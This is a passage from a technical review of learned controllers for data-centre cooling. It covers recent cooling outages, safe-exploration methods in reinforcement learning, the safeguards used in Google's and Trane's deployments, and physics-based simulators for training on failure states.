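A learned controller that acts every five minutes would respond to a sudden failure 2.5 minutes late on average, and up to five minutes late if the failure came just after a decision. The calculations above give a five-minute temperature rise of 125 °C for the hall's air alone, 93 °C for the rack's water, and 13 °C for the hall with its equipment included. The hardware would shut down long before either of the first two rises was complete. If the controller acted every 15 minutes, the rise could reach 40 °C even in the slowest case. Running the controller more often would help only partly, because it would still depend on sensors, network links and power supplies that may have failed along with the cooling.

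Emergency protection therefore relies on hardware and simple local rules. Most servers halt when a built-in sensor passes a threshold, such as 45 °C at the air inlet for one server in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020). According to the study of orbital data centres, protection has to cut a chip's power within a few seconds at most. Moving the work to other computers can preserve the service but takes too long to save the chip. For leaks in liquid-cooled halls, NVIDIA (2026) describes preset policies that set the response according to the leak's location and the number of devices affected. The response can include stopping jobs, isolating computers and operating cooling valves.

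Batteries can keep pumps turning until the generators start, and tanks of chilled water can provide cooling while the chillers restart. In Wild's modelling, the tanks made the larger difference. But battery systems can fail. At Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), the failure of one uninterruptible power supply stopped every chiller and water pump, and the data centre overheated. Staff shut down computers to reduce the heat.

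The learned controller has more influence before a fault, because its settings determine how much margin is left. If it raises the supply air from 25 to 27 °C, the hall in the slow calculation reaches 32 °C 1.9 minutes after a fault instead of 2.6. It may also set how many chillers are running and how much cold water is in the tanks. On an ordinary day, these reserves use energy and provide no benefit.

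The controller's choices matter again during recovery, which can take hours. Wild describes chillers at an unnamed Sydney site that were hard to restart because the returning water had become too hot. The heat can raise the pressure in a chiller's evaporator enough to shut the chiller down again within minutes. Whoever runs the plant then has to decide how much server load to cut and in what order to bring equipment back. A decision every five minutes is frequent enough for this, but a normal log contains few restarts to learn from, and the plant has no margin left to absorb a mistake.

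### Three recent cooling failures

On November 28, 2025, trading stopped for more than ten hours at CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. Its data centre in Aurora, Illinois, had overheated, although the site never lost power. The building's owner, CyrusOne, said that staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather (Energy Connects, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025). CME added that the first repair attempts made the problem worse and that several chillers eventually failed.

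Staff switched the towers to a cold-weather mode on November 26, according to a confidential report described by Carrier Management (2025). Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025), citing the same document, reports that CyrusOne first warned its clients early the next morning, about 12 hours before the cooling outage. The failure thus combined a seasonal changeover, a procedural error and mistaken repairs. A log of normal running might include earlier changeovers that went well, and comparing the new readings with those could have raised an alarm. But the log would not have recorded how the plant responds to the wrong repair. Industry executives told Bloomberg that the incident showed the danger of running without basic automatic controls, so the case is partly an argument for more automation.

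The West US 2 failure began with a thunderstorm that cut mains power to several Microsoft data centres at 04:14 UTC on May 29, 2026. The generators started as planned, but some cooling components faulted and locked themselves out to prevent damage. Temperature alerts followed at 04:24 and automatic server shutdowns at 04:40. Staff had to reset chillers and fluid coolers by hand, and some needed several attempts. They restored normal temperatures by 06:00, less than two hours after the power cut. Engineers then had to check the storage systems for damaged data, and the last services recovered only at 02:30 the next day, about 22 hours after the failure began.

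According to Microsoft's preliminary review, the protective logic appears to have prioritised protecting the cooling equipment over keeping it running, so the equipment locked out completely instead of running at reduced capacity. The faults affected at least one data centre in each of the region's three availability zones, which Microsoft designs to fail separately. Logs from normal operation would show three working plants and perhaps some successful generator tests. A model fitted to those logs would have no data on the lockout, and if it treated the zones as independent, it would assign almost no probability to a failure in all three.

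On August 12, 2026, two power disturbances 25 minutes apart hit a RadiusDC data centre in Phoenix, interrupting one chiller after another and damaging several components. 1GServers' *RadiusDC PHXDC01 Cooling Outage* (2026), a notice from a hosting company in the building, says that planned cooling-tower maintenance worsened the problem. Staff had scheduled a bearing replacement for the next afternoon and tried to bring it forward. The heat then spread to the electrical switchboard rooms and disrupted breakers that feed customers' racks. Another customer, Pivo (2026), reported that two of the four chillers had shut down and needed repair. phoenixNAP's *Higher ambient temperature in the Phoenix DC* (2026) says the company's services returned at 6:23 pm on August 13, about 19 hours after the first disturbance.

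A long log from Phoenix might well contain a single power dip, or a day with a cooling tower out of service. It is much less likely to contain a second dip while the chillers were still recovering from the first, or an overheated switchboard cutting power to the servers. None of the published accounts of these three failures mentions a learned controller.

### Costs short of an outage

Experiments can also damage or wear out equipment. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* reports that opening a valve too fast in a shared liquid loop sends a pressure surge through the pipes, which can exceed their stress rating. Frequent movement also shortens a valve's life. Malik (2026), in *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, reports that rapid swings in AI power demand are already causing batteries, generators and cooling systems to malfunction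 or wear out early. An experiment that works the same equipment harder would add to this strain.

Brief heat does little harm to servers if it stays below the shutdown threshold. The tropical cooling study cites an ASHRAE estimate that servers fail 1.61 times as often at 37.5 °C as at 20 °C. A full day at the higher temperature would add only about 0.17% to a year's expected failures. A more immediate effect is that hot processors slow down, or throttle. In a large AI training job, processors regularly wait for one another's results, so one hot rack can delay thousands of others.

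Clients expect data centres to run 99.999% of the time, according to Carrier Management, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. At that rate, the ten hours of downtime at Aurora would take more than a century to accumulate. Operators typically have to compensate clients for such failures, and Energy Connects notes that some leases let tenants leave over cooling problems. After the outage, Goldman Sachs paused a planned $1.3 billion bond sale for CyrusOne.

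An operator may not know how much depends on a given hall. When several cooling units failed together in an Amazon Web Services hall in May 2026, nearly all trading on the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase stopped for hours. Weaknesses in Coinbase's own systems prolonged the outage, according to InfoQ's *Coinbase Postmortem Reveals How a Localized AWS Failure Triggered a Multi-Hour Trading* (2026).

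The possible savings are small by comparison. Zhan and colleagues saved roughly 4 kW in one production room, which comes to 35 MWh over a year, or about $3,500 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Larger plants save more, but the energy savings from a single room can hardly justify an experiment that risks even one shutdown.

### Breaking things on purpose

Operators cause some failures deliberately, under controlled conditions. Before a data centre opens, engineers commission it with load banks, which are electric heaters that stand in for the servers. They run the plant at its planned load, cut the mains power or stop a pump, and check that the backup takes over. Some operators later repeat some of these tests as failover drills, usually on one piece of equipment at a time and with staff ready to intervene.

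ASME's *Critical Cool Down* describes tests on a coolant distribution unit. Engineers checked whether it could hold a set flow and whether the temperature stayed stable at low and high loads. They also simulated a malfunction in one pump and watched how the other responded. A model could learn from the pump test how flow and temperature behave when one pump takes over from the other, which a log of two healthy pumps does not contain.

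Commissioning data can also help check a simulator. Cundall compared its model of a chilled-water plant with measurements from an October 2025 test that simulated a loss of mains power. The modelled and measured temperatures of the water entering and leaving the storage tanks matched to within 0.2 °C. This is good evidence that the model is accurate for the tanks under one kind of failure, but the comparison did not focus on the servers.

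Small testbeds, like the one Zhan and colleagues built, allow harsher experiments because no customer depends on them. In *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*, Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia studied cooling failures on real servers while varying the processor load, coolant temperature and server type. They measured how chip temperature and power responded, and concluded that such a failure could shut down a data centre. But a few racks in a laboratory cannot reproduce how a large plant's chillers, towers and pumps affect one another.

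A well-recorded full-scale failure can be very informative. *Characterization of Transient Air Temperatures in a Data Center Following Chiller Failure* covers two chiller-pump failures, with measurements of air and water temperatures, water flow, server power and fan speeds. Nobody intervened in the first, while staff managed the second by hand. Comparing them gives some evidence of what the interventions achieved, but two events are too few to separate the effect of the interventions from other differences between the failures.

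Deliberate tests cover equipment faults and load changes much better than they cover extreme weather. Engineers can stop a chiller at any time, but they cannot arrange for record heat during the test. They also have good reason to avoid combining several faults in a building full of servers. Commissioning tests use new, clean equipment, and unlike servers, the simple heaters used in their place do not speed up their fans or throttle when they get hot.

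Liquid cooling adds another gap in the evidence because the industry has not settled how much backup it needs. Uptime Institute's *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling* (2023) expected approaches to diverge until guidance matured, so results from one site may not apply to another. Real failures may not provide the missing evidence soon. In DCD's *How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking*, an executive at NTT Global Data Centers, which operates nearly 200 MW of liquid-cooled capacity, said its installations had not yet had a major failure.

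Test data seldom reach a learned controller's training set, probably for practical reasons. Commissioning tests take place before the operating log begins, and contractors often record the results in their own reports, sometimes only as a pass or a fail. Sensor names and control rules may change after the site is handed over. An engineer cleaning the log for training may remove the data from a drill because they look like errors. Even if the data stay in, the readings may be too infrequent to capture what happened. A 40-second pump handover can fall between two records in a five-minute log, whereas one reading a second would give 40 data points.

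## Exploring within safe limits on a running plant

Planned failure tests are brief and infrequent, but a learned controller makes decisions all day. It could use some of them to try unfamiliar settings, provided the plant stays within its limits. Constrained reinforcement learning states this as an optimisation problem:

maximise E[ Σ γᵏ · *r*(*k*) ], subject to Pr( *T*(*k*) ≤ *T*max ) > 1 − ε at every step *k*

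The first part is the usual goal of a high total reward *r*, with later rewards discounted by γ. The second part requires the temperature *T* to stay at or below its limit with a probability close to 1. The controller cannot be certain of this because the temperature also depends on the server load over the next few minutes, which it cannot know. The operator chooses ε, the small chance of a violation. With a decision every 15 minutes, ε = 0.001 allows about 35 violations a year, and the constraint does not limit how hot the plant gets in any of them.

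Many algorithms enforce a looser constraint, requiring only that the expected total of a safety penalty stay within a set allowance. Zhao, Miao and colleagues note that this allows temporary violations. If the allowance is 10 degree-hours above the temperature limit each month, a controller could use it on twenty half-hours at 1 °C over the limit, or on a single half-hour at 20 °C over, which would probably shut down the hall.

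### Learning from penalties

The simplest way to handle the constraint is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the temperature leaves a chosen range. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a data hall in EnergyPlus, a building simulator, with weather data from Singapore. Every 15 minutes, a learner using the DDPG algorithm chose the temperature and flow of the supply air. Its reward was

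*r* = exp( −0.5 · (*T* − 21)² ) − λ · *P* − 0.1 · *d*

where *P* is the total power of the servers and cooling, λ is a small weight, and *d* is the number of degrees by which the hall is outside 19.5–22.5 °C. The exponential term is highest when the hall is at its target of 21 °C.

The penalty starts 9.5 °C below the study's safety limit of 32 °C. Even so, there were more than 1,000 violations in 50 simulated days, during which the controller made 4,800 decisions. In some, the air was hotter than 47 °C, over 15 °C above the limit. Violations were most frequent in the first ten days, and changing the target temperature did not solve the problem. The study applies its limit to the warm air in the hall, whereas ASHRAE's applies to the air entering the servers, so not every violation would have harmed real equipment.

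The violations occur because the penalty can change the policy only after the learner has overheated the hall and received a lower reward. The learner starts with no such experience, so it has to overheat the hall to find out which actions to avoid. Learning can also be slow. *Phyllis* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) cites a cooling controller that needed about 200,000 steps to learn its policy, or 5.7 years on a real plant.

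### Imitating the old controller and correcting actions

Wang and colleagues' own method, Safari, starts by training the policy to copy the existing controller, minimising the average squared difference between its actions and those in the operating log. Learners that started this way reached a stable reward after about 50 days, compared with about 400 for learners that started from nothing. *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control*, an earlier version of the study by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, reports that the imitating learners had no violations in the first three days. From the fourth day they began to overheat the hall as they explored better policies. Imitation therefore does not keep later exploration safe.

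Safari's second part, action correction, checks each action before the plant carries it out. A transition model *h* predicts the temperature that the proposed action *a* would produce. If the prediction is above the limit, the software replaces *a* with the closest action that the model predicts to be safe:

*a*\* = the *a*′ that minimises ½ ‖ *a*′ − *a* ‖², subject to *h*(*a*′, *P*) ≤ *T*max

Here *P* is the server power. Keeping the change small preserves as much as possible of what the policy has learned.

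For example, suppose the servers give off 100 kW and the policy proposes 5 kg of air per second at 14 °C. At that flow the air warms by 20 °C, so the hall settles at 34 °C. The smallest correction that brings it down to 32 °C is a supply of about 5.5 kg/s at 13.85 °C. Most of the change is in the airflow, because an extra 1 kg/s cools the hall more here than a 1 °C drop in supply temperature does. Those two changes count as equally large in the formula, so the choice of units affects the answer.

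### A safety model fitted only to safe data

The correction depends on *h* being accurate in states the plant has not been in. Wang and colleagues first tried a neural network that predicted the next temperature from the previous 20 control periods. They trained separate versions on three datasets: records from the ordinary controller, records of random actions, and records of random actions clipped to keep the hall marginally safe. They tested each version on randomly sampled states, including unsafe ones.

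The network trained on unrestricted random actions had an average error below 0.5 °C, but this accuracy required data from the overheating that the model was meant to prevent. The other two had large errors because they poorly predicted what happens as conditions approach an unsafe state.

The alternative was an equation for the heat balance of the hall:

d*T*/d*t* = *f* / (ρ*V*) · (*T*supply − *T*) + *Q* / (α*V*)

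The first term is the cooling effect of air entering at flow *f*, and the second is the warming effect of the servers' heat *Q*. The hall's volume *V* and the air density ρ are known, so the log is needed only to estimate α, a constant related to the heat capacity of air. This model had an average error below 0.9 °C on the same kind of test when fitted only to the ordinary controller's records. Safe data were enough because the equation already specifies how the hall responds to untried airflows.

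Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler steady-state version, which assumes that the hall settles within each 15-minute period, and a linear model from earlier research. The next table compares the methods over 50 days of learning. The approximate counts come from the study's percentages.

| Method | Violations | Three-quarters of violations were smaller than |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | about 500 | 14.5 °C |
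| Switching to a fallback controller | about 360 | 7.6 °C |
| Action correction, linear model | about 500 | 2.3 °C |
| Action correction, steady-state model | about 450 | 1.5 °C |
| Action correction, full heat balance | 5 | 0.8 °C |

With the full heat balance, the trained controller used 26.4% less power than EnergyPlus's built-in controller in Singapore's climate and 22.7% less in Chicago's. In a harder test, Wang and colleagues ran the simulation with server loads from a real data centre, which could change every minute. They also added a version that assumes the load will rise as fast as the records show it ever has from its current level. This version had 18 violations, compared with 42 for the standard version and 3,446 for the penalty method. Its average power was 82.2 kW, only slightly more than the penalty method's 79.5 kW and well below the built-in controller's 110.7 kW.

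However, the worst recorded rise came from only four days of load data. If a large AI training job raises the load faster than anything in those four days, the safety margin will be too small.

The simulation also favours the physics model, because EnergyPlus computes the hall temperature with nearly the same heat-balance equation. They differ in details such as heat from lighting and the time the cooling equipment takes to reach its setpoints. But the physics model starts with the correct form of the equation and has to find only one constant, while the neural network has to learn the whole relationship from examples. The comparison shows that a correct equation makes up for missing data, but not how closely this equation describes a real hall with hot spots, leaking aisles and ageing fans.

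Wang and colleagues partly address this with a second simulator, which computes airflow and temperature at 396,032 points in a hall with 299 servers. In this simulator, the method saved 14% compared with PID control and almost always kept the temperature rise from the cold aisle to the hot aisle within its 20 °C limit. But its safety model came from 96 runs of the same kind of simulator, so this test does not measure how the simulator differs from a real hall either.

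The savings also warrant caution because EnergyPlus's built-in controller adjusts only the supply temperature, while the learned one adjusts the airflow as well. In the experiments with the penalty method, the learned controller also cut the servers' own power by more than 20%, because cooler supply air slowed their fans. A real hall could match that reduction only if its fans used at least that share of server power.

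### Fallback switching, Lyapunov functions and safe Bayesian optimisation

Fallback switching lets the learner act freely until the plant reaches an unsafe state, then hands control to a conventional controller. In the version that Wang and colleagues tested, the fallback supplied air at 10 °C and the maximum flow of 15 kg/s. This method had hundreds of violations because it switches controllers only after a violation has occurred. An operator could set the trigger lower, say at 28 °C instead of 32 °C, but would then need to know how far the temperature can rise before the fallback takes effect.

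A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number that is low when the plant is safe, and the controller may choose only actions that keep this number from growing. A simple example is the square of the difference between the hall temperature and 24 °C. At 27 °C the value is 9. The controller must reject an action that leads to 28 °C, because the value would rise to 16, but it may take one that leads to 26 °C, which lowers the value to 4. As long as the controller's predictions are correct, the hall cannot drift towards its limit in small steps.

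Finding a suitable function for a whole plant is harder, and *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* (2021) calls this a major shortcoming. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) constructs one automatically with linear programming. The method provably always returns a policy that meets the constraint, and on a two-dimensional planning task it balanced performance and safety better than common alternatives. But the constraint covers expected costs, so a policy can meet it and still have an occasional bad run. *Toward Model-Assisted Safe Reinforcement Learning for Data Center Cooling Control* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) takes a Lyapunov-based approach to data-centre cooling.

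Safe Bayesian optimisation starts with settings that operators know to be safe and expands the set step by step. It fits a statistical model to the measurements and tries a new setting only if a pessimistic prediction stays within the limit. Suppose the hottest server inlet is at 24 °C when the supply air is at 22 °C, and the inlet limit is 27 °C. If engineers are confident that the inlet warms by at most 1.5 °C per degree of supply temperature, the supply can safely go up to 24 °C. If the inlet reaches 26.2 °C there, the remaining 0.8 °C allows one more step, to about 24.5 °C.

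If the assumed maximum slope is correct, this procedure guarantees with high probability that no trial breaks the limit and that the search finds the best setting it can reach through a chain of safe ones. But the assumption fails at abrupt changes, such as when a compressor trips at a certain water temperature. A result from a mild day may not hold in a heatwave, so the search has to include weather and load in its model or start again when they change.

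Lazic and colleagues used a range-limited random walk on a live server floor. The walk is simpler than any of these methods because it relies on limits that engineers chose from past operation.

### Google's system and the Trane trials

Gamble and Gao described their 2018 system as the first of its kind. Cloud software directly controlled the cooling in several Google data centres, whereas a 2016 predecessor only made recommendations that operators carried out by hand.

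The system had eight safeguards. The software estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded those that scored low. It checked the chosen action against the operators' safety limits, and the local control system checked it again against its own. The software stayed in constant contact with the plant and monitored it for violations. If one occurred, control moved automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid sudden changes. The conventional rules stayed available, and operators could take over at any time.

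Google also kept the settings within a narrow range and accepted lower savings. The energy used per unit of cooling was still 12% below its historical level at launch and about 30% below it after nine months. Because the comparison is with past performance, changes in equipment or server load could account for part of the difference. Gamble and Gao planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

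Luo and colleagues adapted this design for their trials with Trane. The sites were a university cooling plant and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic, so neither was a data centre. Every five minutes, the software generated up to 100,000 candidate actions that met 59 fixed rules about the settings. It then used ten neural networks to predict 24 measurements with limits, such as water temperatures, and kept an action only if

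μ + α · σ ≤ *u*

for each of them. Here μ is the average prediction, σ is the spread among the networks, *u* is the limit, and α was 1. The software makes the same allowance for uncertainty in its energy predictions, but here it rules actions out. With a limit of 7 °C for the supply water, a prediction of 6.4 °C fails if the spread is 0.9 °C.

The software explored in 5% of decisions, or about 14 a day. It chose at random among the remaining actions, favouring those with low predicted energy use or a large spread in the energy predictions. This works well for learning about energy use. But the networks' predictions tend to differ most for actions unlike those in the data, so the safety filter often removes the actions that would provide the most information about the limits.

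The trials tested energy savings more carefully than Google's comparison. The software and Trane's rules controlled each site on alternate days for three months, and Luo and colleagues compared only hours with similar weather and load. The software used 9% less energy than the rules at one site and 13% less at the other. Measurements went outside their limits about as often under the software as under the rules. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, probably because the equipment was close to its maximum capacity, which left the software fewer choices. Errors are also most likely to cause overheating in these conditions.

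Control returned to Trane's rules automatically if the software broke a limit by more than the permitted amount or found no acceptable action. An operator then had to switch the software back on. After a fault, the filter may well reject every action, so the rules would be in control for most of the event. Luo and colleagues also found that their model learned the effects of some equipment better when they trained it only on data from the software's own control, although the rules had produced about ten times as much data. With that training set, the software would learn nothing from an emergency that the rules handled.

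### Developments since 2022

Some researchers have continued working on safe exploration, mainly in simulation. *Phyllis*, the 2023 successor to Safari, deals with changes to a plant, such as new servers or new barriers between hot and cold aisles. It uses a physics model to supervise a short period of exploration, fits new models to the results, and retrains the policy on those models before returning it to the plant. In two simulated data centres, the temperature exceeded its limit by at most 0.74 °C, and the controller adapted eight to ten times faster than one that simply continued learning. It used 5.7–13.8% less total power than PID control. *SafeCool* (Wan, Duan and colleagues, 2023) combines a transition model with a second model that estimates the risk of each action. In simulations, it used up to 13.18% less cooling power than other model-based learners.

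Controllers for live plants have increasingly done most of their learning elsewhere. Zhan and colleagues' production controller learned from logs, and Meta's trains in a simulator. Zhang and colleagues train several policies in a digital twin, a simulator that is kept up to date with sensor data from one particular plant. They test each policy there and have experts review it before it controls the plant. On a real cooling system, this saved up to 4.09% of energy without breaking service agreements. The savings in the Safari simulations were far larger, although the plants and baselines differ.

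Researchers are still cautious about the first steps on real equipment. Naug and colleagues plan to test controllers trained in their simulator on a small physical cooling system, then in shadow mode at a real data centre, and then on a non-critical part of the plant under supervision. Controllers are also still commonly limited to narrow ranges. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) proposes small, auditable changes to supply temperatures and flows at Frontier. *A Safety-Aware Direct Control Optimization Method for Industrial Data Center Cooling Systems* (2026) instead presents a policy with built-in safety constraints that bypasses PID setpoints and controls the equipment directly.

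Zhang and colleagues say the use of reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres is still at an early stage. They cite surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operational decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, a review from September 2026, finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments.

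### The states that safe exploration leaves out

All these methods keep the plant away from the states that lack data. If a safety filter works, the new data contain almost no overheating. An operator who has only used 22 °C supply air can learn from them that 24 °C is also safe, which is useful for saving energy. But they contain little information about what happens above the limit or how to bring the plant back from there.

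Exploration cannot produce a heatwave or a failed chiller either, so when one occurs, the safety model has to predict the behaviour of a plant that differs from the one it learned from. Safari's heat-balance model, for instance, assumes that the airflow matches its setpoint. If half the fans fail, a setpoint of 10 kg/s delivers only 5 kg/s. With a 100 kW load and supply air at 18 °C, the model predicts 28 °C and the action passes the safety check, but the hall actually warms towards 38 °C.

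Even a model that detects the fault may not help. If the remaining fans can deliver only 4 kg/s, the coldest permitted supply air of 10 °C still leaves the hall at 35 °C. No action meets the 32 °C limit, so the correction formula has no solution. The controller needs a different objective, such as keeping the hall as cool as possible while staff reduce the server load. Exploration in a healthy plant does not train the controller for this.

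### How far the fallback rules can help

There is a good case for letting the conventional rules take over in rare states, so that the learned controller does not need to handle them. Engineers write these rules with failures in mind and test some of them before the plant opens, and the rules do not depend on a model fitted to normal data. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) uses such rules as a reference and limits how much worse than them the learned policy may do at any point in any run.

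But when the rules take over, they start with only the margin that the learned controller left. In the slow-warming hall from the earlier calculation, raising the supply air from 25 to 27 °C cut the time to reach 32 °C from 2.6 minutes to 1.9. A fallback that takes 2.2 minutes to restore cooling would therefore act in time at 25 °C but not at 27 °C, even though both settings meet the limit on every ordinary day.

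At one of the Trane sites, a chiller was not supposed to switch on and off more than once every two hours, but the learned model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Luo and colleagues therefore left the number of running chillers to hand-written rules. A learned controller that set this number could turn off a chiller that the plant would need an hour later, and the 15-minute prediction would not show the problem.

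Saving energy does not always reduce the safety margin. Google's operators learned from their first system to spread the cooling load across more equipment, and the 2018 system made colder water than usual in winter. Both changes saved energy and probably left the plant better prepared for a fault. Narrow operating ranges also limit how much of the margin a controller can use up. But neither Gamble and Gao nor Luo and colleagues report a test in which equipment failed and the rules took over from settings the software had chosen. The rules themselves can also fail, as the protective logic at West US 2 did when it locked out the cooling equipment.

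A stronger safeguard is to allow only settings from which the fallback can recover. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) cites work on robots and other systems that keeps a learner within reach of a "region of attraction", the set of states from which a controller can return the system to normal. For the hall above, a simple version of the rule is

*T*supply + (warming rate after the fault) × (time to restore cooling) ≤ *T*max

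With that hall's warming rate of 2.7 °C a minute and a recovery time of 2.2 minutes, the supply air may be no warmer than about 26 °C. The operator would repeat the calculation for each listed fault and apply the strictest limit. This preserves the margin, but it requires the warming rate and recovery time for every fault, at different loads and in different weather. An operating log rarely contains these numbers and safe exploration cannot measure them, so they have to come from deliberate tests or a simulator.

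## Physics-based simulators as a source of unseen states

A physics-based simulator uses equations for heat, flow and equipment to compute how a plant behaves. In the simulator, an engineer can switch off a chiller on a record-hot afternoon and measure how fast the water warms. That rate is one of the numbers needed to check that a fallback controller would act in time. A learned controller can also train in the simulator on states that no operator would allow on the real plant.

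### Why equations reach beyond the data

Energy is conserved during a failure as in normal operation, so heat that the cooling system fails to remove warms the water, air and metal. But most simulators also contain coefficients that engineers fitted to a plant running normally, and a failure can change those coefficients.

Jadhav and Liu's model of Frontier contains both. It applies the energy balance for a water loop to each branch *i* separately:

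*T*return,ᵢ = *T*supply + *Q*ᵢ / (*f*ᵢ · *ṁ* · *c*)

where *f*ᵢ is the branch's share of the total flow. The equation stays true if a pump fails. The shares, 0.244, 0.258 and 0.498, come from operating data with all three branches working.

Suppose the total flow is 400 kg/s, of which the third branch carries 199 kg/s. The branch gives off 10 MW of heat, which warms its water by 12 °C. If its pump fails and its flow falls to 40 kg/s, the total drops to 241 kg/s. The model still uses the branch's old share of the total flow, about 50%, so it assigns 120 kg/s to the branch and predicts a rise of 20 °C. The true rise is 60 °C. An engineer can correct the share by hand if someone notices that it has changed.

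The problem would not show up in the calibration data. Jadhav and Liu removed maintenance shutdowns, sensor anomalies and physically inconsistent readings before fitting the model. This left 47,186 records, compared with 52,560 in a full year of ten-minute readings. The filtering makes sense for a model meant to save energy in steady operation, but it discards some of the few abnormal states recorded at the plant.

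Zhang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that physical equations rule out most of the models that could fit a log, so a learner needs less data to find a good one. However, the performance bound they use depends on the model's largest error over all states and actions, including failures. Better accuracy on normal records does not tighten that bound if the largest error is in a state with a broken pump.

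### Three kinds of simulator

The Safari experiments used EnergyPlus, a whole-building model that divides a building into zones and solves a heat balance for each, using nearly the same equation as Safari's safety model. Each zone has a single average air temperature, so the model cannot show a hot spot at one rack.

EnergyPlus's treatment of control is a bigger limitation for emergencies. According to *Equation-based Object-oriented Modeling and Simulation of Data Center Cooling Systems* (Fu, Zuo and colleagues, 2019), EnergyPlus assumes that local control loops reach their targets without overshoot. It also idealises waiting times, and it gives many machines the flow they request instead of calculating what the pipes would deliver. A simulated plant can therefore recover from a fault more smoothly than a real one.

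Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) calculates air speed and temperature at many points in a hall, nearly 400,000 in Wang and colleagues' second simulator. Meta uses CFD to study new designs and conditions it has never seen, but notes that each run takes a long time and a lot of computing power.

Component models describe each chiller, pump, valve and control loop separately and solve their equations together. Many engineers write them in Modelica, a language that keeps the physical equations separate from the method of solving them. Fu and colleagues published a free Modelica package for air-cooled data centres. For chillers connected in parallel, it requires the pressure drops to match:

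Δ*p*(chiller 1) + Δ*p*(valve 1) = … = Δ*p*(chiller *N*) + Δ*p*(valve *N*)

If one valve closes, the package calculates how the water redistributes among the other chillers. It also smooths valve commands to represent the time real valves take to move. Because the package covers electrical equipment, Fu and colleagues could simulate a blackout as well as normal operation.

| | Whole-building model | CFD | Component model |
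|---|---|---|---|
| Takes in | Building layout, weather, server heat, equipment performance curves | Hall geometry, heat from each rack, supply-air temperature and flow | Data on each machine, pipe layout, control rules, weather, server heat |
| Computes | One air temperature per zone, energy use | Temperature and air speed throughout the hall | Temperatures, flows, pressures and power over time |
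| Cost to run | Low | High | Low to moderate, depending on detail |
| Usually leaves out | Hot spots, overshoot, real flow distribution | Chillers, towers and their controls | Detailed air movement in the hall |

Different types of simulator can be combined. A component model might predict that supply air will reach 30 °C after a chiller failure, and a CFD run could then show which racks receive the hottest air. Training involves far too many steps to run CFD at each one, so learners generally train on simpler models.

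### DeepMind's model of a chiller plant

Chervonyi and colleagues at DeepMind combined short equations for chillers, towers and pumps with commercial software that computes flow and heat in the pipes. Their chiller equation gives the compressor power *W* needed to remove heat *Q* from the chilled water:

*W* = ( *A* − (*B* + *C*) · *Q* − *D* · *Q*² ) / ( *C* + *D* · *Q* )

Engineers estimate the constants *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* from measurements of the chiller. With the made-up values *A* = −50, *B* = 1.15, *C* = −1 and *D* = 0.00005, the chiller uses 141 kW of power to remove 500 kW of heat, 263 kW to remove 1,000 kW, and 419 kW to remove 1,500 kW. Two such chillers sharing the 1,500 kW load would together use 396 kW, less than one chiller alone. At 500 kW, they would use 184 kW, more than one alone. Chervonyi and colleagues found the same kind of crossover in their simulation and in data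 from a real plant.

The simulator also needs the equation in reverse. A PID loop sets the compressor power, and the model calculates how much heat the chiller removes:

*Q* = ( −*b* + √( *b*² − 4*D* · (*C* · *W* − *A*) ) ) / (2*D*), with *b* = *B* + *C* + *D* · *W*

The paper omits the 4 from this formula, so anyone reusing the printed version should add it. With the constants above and 263 kW of power, the formula gives the same 1,000 kW of cooling.

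The water temperatures then follow from conservation of energy. If other losses are negligible, the condenser water receives the heat from the chilled water plus the compressor's power, 1,263 kW in total. At a flow rate of 50 kg/s, it warms by 6 °C.

The chiller equation omits condenser-water temperature, although a real chiller uses more power when that water is hot. The equation's constants stand for several other quantities, so anyone simulating a heatwave has to check whether the constants need new values. In the paper's test of hotter weather, compressor power rose because the building gave off more heat.

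The condenser water next goes to the cooling tower, which it leaves at

*T*out = *T*in − (*T*in − *T*wb) · ( 1 − exp[ −*k* · (pump speed)^*m* · (fan speed)^*n* ] )

*T*wb is the wet-bulb temperature, and the last bracket is the fraction of the gap to it that the tower closes. If water enters at 35 °C, the wet-bulb temperature is 24 °C and the fraction is 0.7, the water leaves at 27.3 °C. At a wet-bulb temperature of 30 °C, it leaves at 31.5 °C. In the equation, the water cannot cool below the wet-bulb temperature at any fan speed, and this limit remains correct in record heat. The fitted values *k*, *m* and *n* are less reliable, because a blocked tower or an unusually high fan speed could change the fraction.

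For fans and pumps, the model makes flow proportional to speed and power proportional to the cube of speed. A regression on measured data gives the constant for each relationship. For several pumps serving several chillers, Chervonyi and colleagues added a correction:

flow = (sum of pump speeds) · ( *a*₁ − *a*₂ · (number of pumps − number of chillers) )

With three pumps and three chillers, the last term is zero. If one chiller shuts while all the pumps keep running, each pump delivers less water because resistance rises. The formula agreed well with plant data for different numbers of pumps and chillers, which gives some support for using it to model this part of a chiller failure.

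The combined model takes about ten seconds to simulate five minutes of plant operation. A simulated year of 105,000 steps would take around 12 days on one copy of the program.

### The exercises in DeepMind's task suite

Chervonyi and colleagues also designed the Industrial Task Suite, which uses the model to create training exercises, each with a goal, a set of controls and limits. The software can add noise to commands and readings, make a sensor drift, change the weather, or start the plant from an unusual temperature. The learner can run zero to three chillers and request chilled water between 4 and 24 °C, a range that would be reckless to test on a live plant.

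The basic reward is

*r* = 1 / ( *W*/α + 1 )

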